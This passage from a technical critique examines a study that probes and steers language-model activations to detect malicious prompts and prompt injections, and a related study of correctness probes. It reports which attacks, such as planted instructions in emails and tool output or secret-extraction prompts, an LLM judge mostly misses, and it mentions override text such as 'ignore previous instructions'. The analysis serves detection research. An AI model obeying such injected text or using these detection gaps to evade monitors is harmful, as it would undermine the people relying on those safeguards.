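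Let D be the number of disagreements, M the number of prompts that the datasets label malicious and V the number that the model calls malicious. M − V is the number of missed attacks minus the number of wrongly flagged harmless prompts, and D is their sum, so

missed attacks = (D + M − V) / 2.

If the shares in the first table hold, about 58% of the prompts in a sample with 100 from each source should have the label "malicious". For Llama, M is then about 1,024, and the number of missed attacks is (951 + 1,024 − 568) / 2, or about 704. Missed attacks would account for about 74% of Llama's disagreements and 69% of Gemma's (own calculation).

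On these estimates, Llama would have called about 31% of the attacks and 33% of the harmless prompts malicious, and Gemma about 35% and 40%. The verdicts would then match the dataset labels no better than random answers. The exact shares are uncertain, since LeVi and colleagues describe Yanismiraoui and LLMail as mixed, while Fomin found only attacks in them. If all seven datasets that LeVi and colleagues call mixed were half malicious, missed attacks would make up 69% of the disagreements for Llama and 65% for Gemma. Both models would still flag a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the attacks.

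The same Llama model did better when Fomin gave it a system prompt with instructions to classify each text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 85.8% of harmful requests, 60.0% of jailbreaks and 4.4% of harmless texts. It missed most attempts to extract a secret (31.8% flagged), instructions planted in tool output (21.5%) and instructions planted in emails and other documents (7.1%). At these rates, 100 prompts from each of the 18 sources would get about 530 "malicious" verdicts, close to the 568 in the experiment, but the verdicts would disagree with the dataset labels on only about 32% of prompts, compared with 54% in the experiment (own calculation).

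The format of the question may be the cause. LeVi and colleagues join the instruction directly to the prompt, so a model may respond to the prompt instead of judging it. If the prompt asks whether penguins can fly, a "no" could mean that the prompt is harmless or that penguins can't fly. Injected text that tells the model to ignore its instructions could also determine the answer, if the model obeys. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge in a figure caption that the self-label for this question is "not always well defined".

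The wording also combines two criteria that only partly overlap, *prompt injection* and *malicious instruction*. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal of getting content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism of overriding instructions from an application or a user. Without such instructions to override, a text is not an injection, even if it looks like one. By this definition, a request for a bomb-making tutorial is malicious but not an injection. A planted sentence that makes a translation tool write code is an injection even if the code is harmless.

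Under this definition, the yes-or-no instruction that causes the activation shift can also turn the text that follows it into an injection. A text that says to ignore all previous instructions has nothing to override when the model receives it alone. When the yes-or-no instruction comes first, the text has an instruction to override.

A jailbreak consists of a request and a wrapper, such as a role-play. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) labels a jailbreak by its request alone, on the grounds that a wrapper does not make the request more or less harmful. But a model asked whether a prompt is malicious may well say yes because of the wrapper, even if the request is harmless. The model's answers could therefore disagree with the labels in WildJailbreak, where about one prompt in ten is labelled "benign".

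For other prompts, the answer depends on information that isn't in the text. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which describes tests of a detector for malicious prompts, points out that the same prompt can be benign in one application and malicious in another. "Repeat the password" is an ordinary request if the user has just set the password, but an attack if a system prompt forbids revealing it, as in Fomin's version of Mosscap. Even a model with excellent judgement might disagree with the dataset label on such prompts.

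Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Fomin tried four prompts for the Llama judge on planted instructions and harmless texts. With the basic prompt, the judge caught 11% of the planted instructions. Mentioning them by name raised this to 23.5%, and adding three examples raised it to 46%. Telling the model that it was a security analyst raised it to 93%, but it also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 40.6% of those from OpenOrca. Each prompt would produce different self-labels, so a probe would read a different "judgement" each time. It's doubtful that any of these answers reflects a stable assessment of maliciousness in the model.

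### The test on disputed prompts

LeVi and colleagues argue that their probe follows the model's verdicts rather than the dataset labels. They trained it only on the verdicts, then looked at the prompts where verdict and label differ. The probe matched the verdict on 69.3% of these prompts for Llama (95% confidence interval 66.3–72.1%) and 73.7% for Gemma (70.9–76.4%). Since both intervals lie above 50%, they conclude that the activations encode the model's verdict.

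The probes should be compared with a rule that always predicts "not malicious", not with 50%, because the models gave that verdict on most of the disputed prompts. By the estimate above, this rule would match the model's verdict on about 74% of disputed prompts for Llama and 69% for Gemma, without reading any activations. The Llama probe does worse than this rule, and the Gemma probe does about four points better.

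A fairer comparison is a probe that guesses at random but says "not malicious" as often as the real one. Let f be the share of disputed prompts with the verdict "not malicious" and b the share of prompts to which the probe gives this answer. Then

agreement by chance = f · b + (1 − f) · (1 − b).

Based on the published recall and false-alarm rates, b is about 0.71 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, which gives a chance agreement of about 60% and 57% respectively (own calculation). The real probes exceed this by roughly 9 and 16 points, about half and two thirds of their apparent lead over 50%. The value of b is approximate because the published rates seem to be averages over datasets. For any b between 0.6 and 0.8, chance agreement would lie between 55% and 64% for Llama and between 54% and 62% for Gemma, so the probes would still do better than random guessing.

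If the published accuracies cover all prompts and belong to the same probes, the probe must have been right on about 61% of undisputed prompts (those on which the two labels agree) for Llama and 56% for Gemma. Always answering "not malicious" would have been equally accurate, because the model gave this verdict on the same shares of undisputed prompts (own calculation). A probe that mostly outputs "not malicious" would do better on disputed prompts than on undisputed ones, because the model gave this verdict more often on disputed prompts. A probe that reads the model's verdict shouldn't show this advantage.

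LeVi and colleagues also don't report the most important comparison for the method, which is how often a probe on the raw activations matched the verdict on disputed prompts. That probe would have trained on the same self-labels, and its overall accuracy was only two or three points lower, so it might well have matched the verdict almost as often. Neither probe had much opportunity to learn the dataset labels, since these were almost unrelated to the verdicts in the training data. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of the training labels than about the effect of the instruction.

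### Choosing training data

LeVi and colleagues also tried to use the activations to decide which dataset to add to a detector's training data. Suppose a developer has ten datasets, expects attacks from a new source, and can add one of six others. Testing each option requires labelled examples from the new source. The choice would be much easier if the dataset whose activations are most similar to the new source's also helped the most.

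They simulated this choice 50 times, each time drawing ten datasets for the base B, one for the target T and six candidates at random. The benefit of a candidate C is the change in accuracy on the target,

benefit(C, T) = accuracy(B + C, T) − accuracy(B, T).

A predictor combines one of the eight variants from the previous section with one of eight measures of similarity. It succeeds if it ranks the most beneficial candidate first. A random choice would succeed one time in six (16.7%). The paper reports a new sample of 500 prompts per dataset that doesn't overlap with the earlier 100. This would require at least 600 prompts in each dataset, but Fomin counts only 520 in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench and 114 in Gandalf.

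The table shows some of the rank correlations between similarity and benefit. Linear CKA compares how activations vary within two sets, while the other measures compare averages.

| Measure of similarity | Raw activation | Prefixed activation | Activation shift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Linear CKA | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
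| Cosine, malicious prompts only | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Cosine, benign prompts only | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

According to the abstract, similarity between raw activations is almost unrelated to performance. This is true of plain cosine similarity, but the highest correlation among the 64 predictors, 0.45, comes from raw activations compared on benign prompts only. The single predictor that most often picked the best candidate was the raw activation with linear CKA, which succeeded in 26 of 50 trials (52%). The best pair of predictors, which averages the rankings from the prefixed activation with cosine and from QuestionDelta with CKA, succeeded in 31 (62%), so using the instruction added five successes.

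Even this gain may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the best of 1,568 pairs using the same 50 trials that they report. A single pair with a true success rate of 52% would succeed in 31 or more of 50 trials about one time in ten (own calculation). Many of the pairs resemble each other, but with so many to choose from, at least one is likely to score this well by chance. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too optimistic for this reason and call for a test on independent data.

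A simpler explanation for the correlations is the mix of labels. Several datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless texts. If the target contains only attacks, accuracy is the share of its texts that the detector flags, and adding another dataset of attacks probably makes the detector flag more texts of every kind. Any similarity measure that separates attack datasets from harmless ones would then appear to predict the benefit. The paper includes no predictor based only on the share of malicious prompts, so it's unclear how much the activations add beyond that share.

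Some of the correlations are also hard to reconcile with the definitions, such as the gap between InputDelta and Interaction on Euclidean distance discussed earlier. Prefixed and QuestionDelta also differ only by a fixed vector, and their Euclidean correlations are nearly equal, as expected (0.28 and 0.27). If rescaling every vector had caused the gap, these two would probably differ as well, so the cause may be specific to Interaction, such as a mistake in the code that computes it. CKA in its usual form also ignores fixed vectors, but its correlation is 0.28 for Prefixed and 0.03 for QuestionDelta. QuestionDelta with CKA is one member of the best pair.

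The paper's headline figure of 94.7% comes from a combination of three predictors that succeeded in 18 of 19 trials. All three compare malicious prompts only with other malicious prompts, and benign prompts only with other benign prompts, so they need datasets that contain both classes. This requirement excluded the other 31 trials, along with single-class candidates in the remaining 19. Removing those candidates makes the task easier because there are fewer to choose from.

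LeVi and colleagues list seven of the 18 datasets as mixed. With random targets, about 19 of the 50 trials would therefore be usable, which matches the 19 reported. On average, only about two of the six candidates in those trials would also be mixed. If the best candidate means the best of these mixed candidates, a random choice would be right about 55% of the time, not 16.7%, and one of the first three random choices would be right about 98% of the time (own calculation). Choosing the best of 220 triples on 19 trials could account for much of the gap between 55% and 94.7%.

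The number 19 also suggests that the classes came from the dataset labels, not from the model's verdicts as the paper says. Llama and Gemma each gave hundreds of "malicious" and "not malicious" verdicts, and these apparently didn't split by dataset, so more than seven datasets should have contained both. If the researchers did use dataset labels, their selection method relies on human labels, although they claim it doesn't.

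Finally, they tested how many prompts the best triple needs. On the 15 trials that were usable at every sample size, it picked the best candidate 78.3% of the time with 16 prompts per dataset and 86.7% of the time with all available prompts. 86.7% of 15 trials is 13 successes and two failures. If these 15 trials are among the original 19, which contained only one failure, this result contradicts the earlier one.

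## Experiment on objects and places

On the malicious prompts, the models' own answers were barely better than random, so there was little for a probe to detect. LeVi and colleagues also asked the same models easier questions, such as whether a camel is found in the desert. On these questions, the probes scored much higher and the instruction made a larger difference.

The inputs are the 80 objects mentioned earlier, each a single word or a short name. The desert list includes animals and plants ("scorpion", "date palm"), places ("oasis") and things people take there ("caravan", "turban"). The ocean list includes "kelp" and "lighthouse". The neutral objects, such as "violin", "passport" and "cheese", should have nothing to do with deserts, oceans or Egypt.

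Two of the three instructions are the questions "Is it found in the desert?" and "Is it found in the ocean?", each followed by "Object:" and the word. The third is the story about Bob, who rode a desert animal in Egypt, with a question about whether the object could be that animal.

### Nine comparisons

The probes are trained on self-labels with one object left out at a time. The AUROC is calculated from the scores of all 80 left-out objects. The third column shows how many objects the model accepted.

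| Model | Instruction | "Yes" verdicts | Raw activation | Prefixed activation | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Desert | 25 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ocean | 22 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bob | 8 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Desert | 26 | 0.861 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ocean | 26 | 0.879 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bob | 13 | 0.936 | 0.921 | 0.943 |
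| Qwen-2.5-32B | Desert | 15 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Ocean | 17 | 0.837 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Bob | 2 | 0.032 | 0.962 | 1.000 |

The activation shift beats the raw activation in every row. The prefixed activation does worse than the raw activation on Llama's ocean question (0.964 against 0.969) and Gemma's Bob question (0.921 against 0.936), although LeVi and colleagues list among their findings that it also wins in every row. The gain from the better of the two instructed versions fits their description of 6 to 10 points in only three of the nine rows. It is about three points or less in four rows and 15 or more in two.

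Several of these differences are too small to interpret. An AUROC of about 0.95 with 25 positives among 80 objects has a standard error of about 0.03 (own calculation), which is larger than the shift's gain on any of Llama's three questions. On Gemma's Bob question, the shift correctly orders only about six more of the 871 pairs than the raw activation does. The gains of 0.07 to 0.15 on the desert and ocean questions for Gemma and Qwen are harder to explain by chance. However, all nine rows use the same objects, so the shift's nine wins are weaker evidence than nine independent wins would be.

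Accuracy shows the same contrast between places and Bob. On the desert and ocean questions, probes on the prefixed activation were right for 86% to 96% of the objects, while always answering "no" would be right for 68% to 81%. On the Bob question, always answering "no" is more accurate than any of the nine probes (own calculation). The probes rank the objects well but predict "yes" for far too many of them. For example, Llama answered "yes" for eight objects, while the raw probe predicted "yes" for 27.

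### The row with two positives

Qwen accepted only two objects as Bob's animal. The probe on the raw activation scored 0.032, far worse than guessing, because it ordered only 5 of the 156 pairs correctly. Random scores would do this badly only about 0.4% of the time (own calculation), so something must have systematically lowered the scores of the two accepted objects.

Leave-one-out testing can push a probe's AUROC below chance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) point out in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that removing a positive example lowers the share of positives in the training data, while removing a negative raises it. For Qwen, the share is 1 in 79 when the test object is a positive and 2 in 79 when it is a negative. Probes tend to predict values close to this share, so the positives get lower scores than the negatives. On random data, where a fair test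 would give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. They also found real datasets on which the AUROC was 0. They correct the bias by also removing a random example of the opposite class from the training data each time, which keeps the share constant. After this correction, no dataset had an AUROC below 0.4.

The bias hurts weak probes more than strong ones, because a strong probe's predictions stay further from the average. It could therefore exaggerate the instruction's advantage over the raw activation in the other rows too. The many false alarms on the Bob question suggest that LeVi and colleagues gave rare positives extra weight in training, which would remove part of the bias. Even with that weighting, a probe tested on one of Qwen's two positives has only one positive in its training data.

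The shift has a perfect score in this row because the two positives take the top two places. Random scores would produce this result only once in 3,160 times (own calculation), so the shifts of these two objects do seem to resemble each other. But two objects provide very little evidence about judgements in general.

### What the probe gains from the instruction

The average AUROC, excluding the row with two positives, is 0.91 for the raw activation, 0.96 for the prefixed activation and 0.97 for the shift (own calculation). Most of the gain comes from the instruction, and subtraction adds little. The shift scores higher than the prefixed activation in seven of the nine rows, ties in one and scores lower only on Llama's desert question. On the malicious prompts, subtraction removed the whole gain on Llama and Gemma.

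Nobody has tested why, so this explanation is conjecture. All the raw object prompts have the same template and almost the same length, and the model presumably prepares a similar reply to each bare word. The raw activations therefore differ mainly because the objects differ. Much of that difference, such as whether the object is an instrument or a vehicle, has nothing to do with deserts and is likely to remain when the question comes first, so subtraction would cancel it.

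Long, varied prompts call for very different replies, such as a refusal, a piece of code or an answer to an email. With the yes-or-no instruction in front, the model no longer needs most of its preparation for those replies, so that preparation appears in the raw activation but not in the prefixed one. Subtracting the raw activation would then add noise. Anyone with the saved activations could check this by measuring how much of the raw activation carries over to the prefixed one.

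The small training set may also favour subtraction. With about 1,700 examples, a probe can learn to ignore more of the irrelevant variation without subtraction. Training the malicious-prompt probe on only 79 prompts would help separate the two explanations.

In all nine rows, the verdicts and activations come from slightly different prompts, because only the labelling prompt begins with "Answer in yes or no only". LeVi and colleagues define the self-label as the model's answer to the same prompt whose activations they read, so their experiment departs from their definition.

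LeVi and colleagues could have added a control without running the models again, by training a probe to predict the desert verdicts from the activations recorded with the ocean question. Both questions require the same kind of answer about the same objects, but only one mentions deserts. If the ocean question helped as much as the desert question, the gain would come from asking any question about an object, as it may have done when David and Fomin asked models to sort prompts into meaningless classes.

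### The story about Bob

The Bob instruction is meant to test whether a model combines several facts. A lizard is a desert animal, but nobody rides one, so the model has to use both the riding and the desert to prefer the camel. LeVi and colleagues compute a class-mean direction for each of the three instructions and compare the directions by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two directions are perpendicular.

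| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and desert | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Bob and ocean | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Desert and ocean | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The Bob and desert directions are almost perpendicular on Llama. LeVi and colleagues conclude that the story produces a separate feature on Llama, but only a partly separate one on Gemma. The directions also work on objects not used to compute them. The Bob direction predicts the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma.

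A low cosine is weak evidence for a combined concept, though. The Bob direction on Llama is computed from only eight positives, and random error in an average of eight activations makes its cosine with any other direction smaller. Computing the Bob direction twice from different objects would show how much of the gap comes from this error. The prompts also differ in wording, since only the Bob prompt is a story and only it omits the word "Object:". On Llama, the desert direction is much more similar to the ocean direction than to the Bob direction, although hardly anything on the lists belongs in both places. Perhaps the two place questions share a direction for "yes" that the story's wording changes.

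The comparison of camel and lizard is supposed to show what the Bob direction represents. A higher score means the object lies further in the direction of the "yes" objects.

| Model | Direction | Camel | Lizard | Camel minus lizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bob | −94.3 | −125.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Desert | 44.7 | −28.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bob | 5,507 | −17,229 | 22,737 |
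| Gemma-2-9B | Desert | −14,690 | −18,182 | 3,491 |

Gemma's scores are larger mainly because its activations are about 35 times as long. The Bob direction ranks the camel above the lizard on both models, but so does the desert direction. The test assumes that "desert" alone cannot tell the two animals apart. Since the desert direction does, the Bob direction may also do so without combining anything, for instance because camels are more typical of deserts. On Llama, the desert direction gives the lizard almost the same score as a whale (−31.6), so it seems to measure how typical of deserts an object is, not just whether it lives there. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that the Bob direction isn't unique in separating this pair.

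Most of the positive labels are also wrong. The camel is the only animal among the 80 objects that people commonly ride, so a model that combined all the facts should accept only the camel. Llama accepted eight objects and Gemma accepted 13, so at least seven of Llama's positives and 12 of Gemma's fail the condition that the Bob direction is supposed to represent (own calculation). The direction reflects what the accepted objects have in common, which could be a loose association with Egypt or deserts.

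To check whether the feature is present without the story, LeVi and colleagues project the raw activations of four objects onto the Bob direction. All four values are negative, so they infer that the separation comes from the context. But the sign of a projection depends on where zero lies, so only the order of the objects matters. The camel has the lowest value on Llama, which supports their conclusion, but the highest on Gemma (−6.2, compared with −34.5 for the lizard). The first table is better evidence, because probes on the raw activation predicted the Bob verdicts with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.936. The raw activations of these two models therefore contain most of the information about the verdicts, even if it lies along other directions.

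A better test would use new objects that separate the conditions. Horses and elephants can be ridden but are not typical desert animals, scorpions and fennec foxes live in deserts but can't be ridden, and camels meet both conditions. If the Bob direction ranked camels above both groups and neither a "desert" nor a "can be ridden" direction did, this would be good evidence for a combined concept.

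### How much the mean shift explains

The mean shift contains whatever an instruction does to all inputs alike. LeVi and colleagues argue that a useful feature should be close to a single such vector, so they look for a low reconstruction error ε, which is 0 if adding the mean shift reproduces every prefixed activation and 1 if it is no better than adding nothing. They also tried adding the shift in small steps, with each layer receiving the part that arises at that layer.

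| Instruction | Llama, final layer | Llama, every layer | Gemma, final layer | Gemma, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.83 | 2.34 | 0.64 | 1.42 |
| Ocean | 0.82 | 2.35 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| Bob | 0.69 | 1.66 | 0.59 | 1.96 |
| Malicious prompt | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

ε is easier to interpret when squared, because the squared length of the shifts splits exactly into a part shared across inputs and a part that varies between them. If ε is 0.83, about 69% of the squared length varies and 31% is shared. The shared part is about 59% for Gemma's desert question and 65% for its Bob question, but only 6% for the malicious-prompt instruction on Llama and 18% on Gemma. These percentages are this report's own calculations, and they are approximate because ε averages lengths, not squared lengths.

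LeVi and colleagues count it as a finding that adding the mean shift at the final layer is better than adding nothing in all eight cases. This was almost certain in advance, because they computed the mean shift from the same inputs on which they tested it. The mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them, so it cannot do worse than the zero vector by that measure. Even if 80 shifts of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, ε would be about 0.994 rather than 1 (own calculation).

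A low ε also doesn't mean that the answer is easy to read. In the earlier example with two numbers, the shifts were (1, 2) for a "yes" and (1, −2) for a "no", and ε was 0.89. If the instruction had a larger effect on every object and the shifts were (2, 2) and (2, −2), ε would fall to 0.71, but the difference between the verdicts would be the same. The Bob instruction may have the lowest ε because a whole story changes every activation more than a short question does.

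The errors above 1 mean that adding the shift at every layer left the activations further from the target than adding nothing. LeVi and colleagues suggest that interactions between the additions accumulate. Part of the cause may be double counting, since a vector added at an early layer already makes the later layers produce some of the changes that the method then adds again. For the malicious-prompt instruction, this method still came closer to the right direction, with a cosine of 0.48 instead of 0.31 on Llama. It lets the later layers respond to the particular prompt, which a fixed vector added at the end does not.

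### Steering the answer

The evidence so far only shows what someone can read from the activations. To find out what changes the model's answers, LeVi and colleagues used activation steering, adding a vector to the activations after the final layer. They tried both the class-mean direction and the mean shift. The strength τ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the prefixed activation.

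They asked the yes-or-no questions about 12 neutral objects, such as "piano" and "bicycle". The models normally answer "no" to nearly all of these questions. The table shows how many more "yes" answers the models gave after steering.

| Model | Vector | Strength 0.3 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Class-mean direction, desert | +2 | +11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Class-mean direction, ocean | 0 | +11 |
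| Llama-3.1-8B | Class-mean direction, Bob | +2 | +12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Class-mean direction, malicious | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean shift, desert | not listed | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean shift, malicious | not listed | +2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Class-mean direction, desert | +11 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Class-mean direction, ocean | +12 | +12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Class-mean direction, Bob | +12 | +5, with 7 invalid answers |
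| Gemma-2-9B | Class-mean direction, malicious | 0 | 12 invalid answers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mean shift, desert | −1 | not listed |

Six of the 12 objects (violin, library, calendar, museum, stadium and bridge) were also among the 80 used to compute the object directions, so only half the test objects were new. This overlap probably matters little, but the place where the researchers added the vector is a much bigger problem.

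After the final layer, there is no computation left except the step that turns the activation into scores for the next token. As derived earlier for Llama-style models, the answer is "yes" rather than "no" when q · a > 0, where a is the final activation and q is a fixed vector built from the "yes" and "no" rows of the unembedding matrix. Adding a steering vector s changes this condition to

q · a + q · s > 0.

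The term q · s is the same for every object, so steering moves every answer towards "yes" by the same amount before the model's final rescaling. An answer flips once this amount exceeds its distance from zero. If the answers for the 12 neutral objects are at similar distances from zero, they will flip at about the same steering strength.

Suppose the class-mean direction comes from the prefixed activations and the verdicts come from the same prompts. By definition, q · a is positive for every "yes" object and zero or negative for every "no" object, so its average must be higher for the "yes" objects. Adding enough of the class-mean direction will therefore turn any "no" into a "yes", unless a third token overtakes both (own derivation). The real experiment differs slightly, because the labelling prompt has an extra sentence and the formula of LeVi and colleagues uses class averages of the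 shifts. Still, flipping 11 or 12 answers is close to what we would expect from how the method is constructed, and we learn little from it about how the model judges deserts.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained single vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model. The last-layer vector worked much like inserting a particular word at the start of the reply, such as "Step" in Llama or "To" in Qwen. For Qwen, writing "To" after each prompt gave about 75% of the vector's improvement in accuracy. In the object experiment, the corresponding word would be "yes".

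The strength is also high. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation, it makes up half of the squared length of the result at a strength of 1.0 and about 8% at 0.3 (own calculation). *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, also uses a strength of 1.0 for its smallest model. But it adds the vector about 70% of the way through the model, where later layers can still process it, and compares the result with random directions of the same length. LeVi and colleagues report no such comparison. When Jang and colleagues steered at an intermediate layer, random directions had practically no effect. Gemma's results at 0.3 are therefore more convincing than Llama's at 1.0, but they still concern the final layer.

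A useful control would be to add the desert direction while asking the ocean question, or while asking whether a piano is a vehicle. If those answers also became "yes", the direction would represent "yes" rather than "found in the desert".

### Steering longer texts

Free text gives a rough version of this control, because most of it doesn't begin with "yes" or "no". LeVi and colleagues had the models write up to 128 tokens from themed prompts and counted words related to the concept, such as "sand" or "water". Across the 81 tests in their table with the class-mean directions for desert, ocean and Bob, the number of related words rose in 12, fell in nine and stayed the same in 60 (own calculation). On Gemma, a strength of 1.0 made the model answer the desert question with a clean "yes" for all 12 objects but broke its ordinary writing.

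The researchers blame the measurement, since the effect would have to persist through a long text in an unfamiliar format. That may be part of the reason, but a vector that mainly makes "yes" more likely would produce the same pattern, because "yes" is rarely a sensible next word in a description of the sea. They acknowledge that their method gives no comparable control over free text.

### The malicious-prompt direction

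The class-mean direction for malicious prompts flipped the verdict on none of the 12 neutral objects in either model. LeVi and colleagues take this to mean that the verdict on harmless inputs is "more entrenched" and that no single direction at the final layer determines it. The second claim conflicts with how Llama computes its answer, because q is a single direction at that layer, and adding enough of it would raise "yes" above "no" for any input.

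More likely, the class-mean direction was a poor estimate of q. The malicious prompts come from 18 very different sources, and the models' verdicts on them were close to arbitrary, so the averages for "yes" and "no" differ in topic, length and style as well as in verdict. Because the method fixes the total length of the added vector, these irrelevant differences make the part that affects the answer smaller. The test objects were also very unlike malicious prompts.

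LeVi and colleagues also claim that a low reconstruction error predicts that steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) supports a similar idea with much more data. On 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. However, Braun measured agreement among the same differences that produced the steering vector. LeVi and colleagues' reconstruction error describes the mean shift, but they flipped the answers with a different vector, the class-mean direction.

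The prediction fails for the mean shift itself. On Gemma, the desert question's mean shift had an ε of 0.64, one of the lower values, but did not change any "no" answers to "yes" at a strength of 0.3. On Llama, the malicious-prompt instruction's mean shift had the highest ε and flipped as many answers as the desert question's did. The apparent link between ε and steering is based on a single contrast between the object questions and the malicious-prompt instruction, which differ in many other ways.

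### What a mean shift can control

Stolfo and colleagues had much more success with mean shifts, although they computed them in the same way. Besides the reply formats described earlier, they steered text length using the mean shift of requests to be brief. In one example, the model Phi-3 wrote a 324-word film plot without steering, and the plot shrank to 228, 203, 81 and finally 23 words as they increased the steering strength. When the prompt already set a maximum number of sentences, adding the mean shift made the model keep to the limit more often for every maximum from one to five.

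They added the vectors at intermediate layers, chosen separately for each instruction on other examples. The remaining layers could then combine the vector with the content of the request. For formats, they also adjusted the strength to each input, using

c = z̄ − x · d,

where d is the mean shift scaled to length one, x is the current activation and z̄ is the average value of the activation along d when the instruction is present. Adding c · d gives the activation exactly this average value along d. An activation that already has it stays unchanged, so the method is less likely to push too far than one that always adds a vector of the same relative length.

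Averaging also suits some instructions better than others. An instruction to reply in JSON or to be brief requires the same thing whatever the topic, so averaging keeps what is needed. The right answer to the desert question is "yes" after "camel" and "no" after "piano", and averaging removes this difference. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar limit with instructions to end the reply with a given sentence, which varied from request to request. When the prompt did not include the instruction, steering did not improve compliance at any layer in any of their four models. They suggest that the average fails to capture the particular sentence.

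Even when an instruction is the same for every input, its mean shift may not make the model follow it. The mean shift of a request to avoid a word made that word more likely, apparently because the request mentions it. The researchers had to subtract the vector for including the word instead. For the instruction to answer with "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe", they found no layer where the vector was useful in any of the four models, with or without the instruction in the prompt. For some instructions, the vector pushed the model so strongly towards related tokens that the model repeated them.

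In the steering test of LeVi and colleagues, the mean shift could also add little, because the prompts already contained the desert question and the vector only added the question's average effect a second time. A more informative experiment, suggested by the method of Stolfo and colleagues, would add the mean shift of the desert question at an intermediate layer while the model reads only the word "camel" or "piano". If the model then answered "yes" for "camel" and "no" for "piano", that would mean the vector carries the question and the later layers supply the judgement.

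## Correctness against the model's own opinion

Unlike the probes of LeVi and colleagues, a probe trained on dataset labels is meant to show whether an answer is correct. But it may detect the model's opinion instead, because dataset labels and self-labels usually agree. Lu therefore tested probes on answers where the two conflict, such as when a model answered 197 for 14 × 14 and then judged that answer correct.

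### Four groups of answers

The experiment used 5,549 maths questions, most of them word problems, and 17,856 questions about who played a character in a film. Four models answered each question eight times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ. For each model, Lu kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. An answer counted as endorsed if the probability of "yes" was at least 0.7, and as rejected if it was 0.3 or less. If either answer in a pair fell in between, Lu dropped both.

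| Group | Answer | Verdict | Example for 14 × 14 | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Endorsed | 196, "yes" | 2,139 | 927 |
| B | Correct | Rejected | 196, "no" | 168 | 1,853 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | 197, "yes" | 1,719 | 293 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | 197, "no" | 588 | 2,487 |

Qwen endorsed 84% of these maths answers, while Llama rejected 78% of the film answers, including two thirds of the correct ones (own calculation). In groups B and C, the model's opinion conflicts with correctness. A probe for correctness should score B higher than C, and a probe for the model's opinion should score C higher than B.

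Lu reads the activation at the last token of the answer, before the model receives the question about its belief, so the question cannot affect the activation. By contrast, the prefixed activations of LeVi and colleagues already determine the verdict. A linear probe on Lu's activations is not guaranteed to predict the verdict, so success would mean that some of the model's opinion is present before anyone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers related evidence. Steering the activation just after an answer changed the confidence the model later stated, while steering at the first token of the answer had no effect.

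### The score on conflict cases

Let μ_A to μ_D be the average activations of the four groups. Lu compares three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_truth = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The mixed direction, W_mix, comes from comparing correct answers that the model endorsed with wrong answers that it rejected, so correctness and opinion change together. The opinion direction, W_meta, comes from comparing endorsed and rejected answers that are equally correct. The correctness direction, W_truth, comes from comparing correct and wrong answers that received the same verdict from the model. The mixed direction is the sum of the other two.

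To predict how the mixed direction ranks the conflict cases, Lu assumes that each activation x is a sum of separate contributions:

x = α · o · c + β · s · e + η · o · s · z + noise.

Here o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The vectors c and e are the directions along which correctness and opinion change the activation, and α and β are the strengths of these changes. The third term allows for an interaction between the two. It is the same for B and C, and it cancels in W_mix as well. Substituting the values for each group gives

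W_mix = 2βe + 2αc

μ_C − μ_B = 2βe − 2αc.

The average score of group C minus that of group B is the product of these two vectors. The cross terms cancel, whatever the angle between c and e, which leaves

4β²‖e‖² − 4α²‖c‖².

If the opinion has a strength of 2, correctness has a strength of 1, and c and e have length one, the difference is 16 − 4 = 12. The strengths are squared, so an opinion twice as strong counts four times as much. If c and e are also perpendicular and there is no interaction or noise, we can write each activation as two numbers, correctness first and opinion second, and W_mix is (2, 4).

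| Group | Activation | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct and endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
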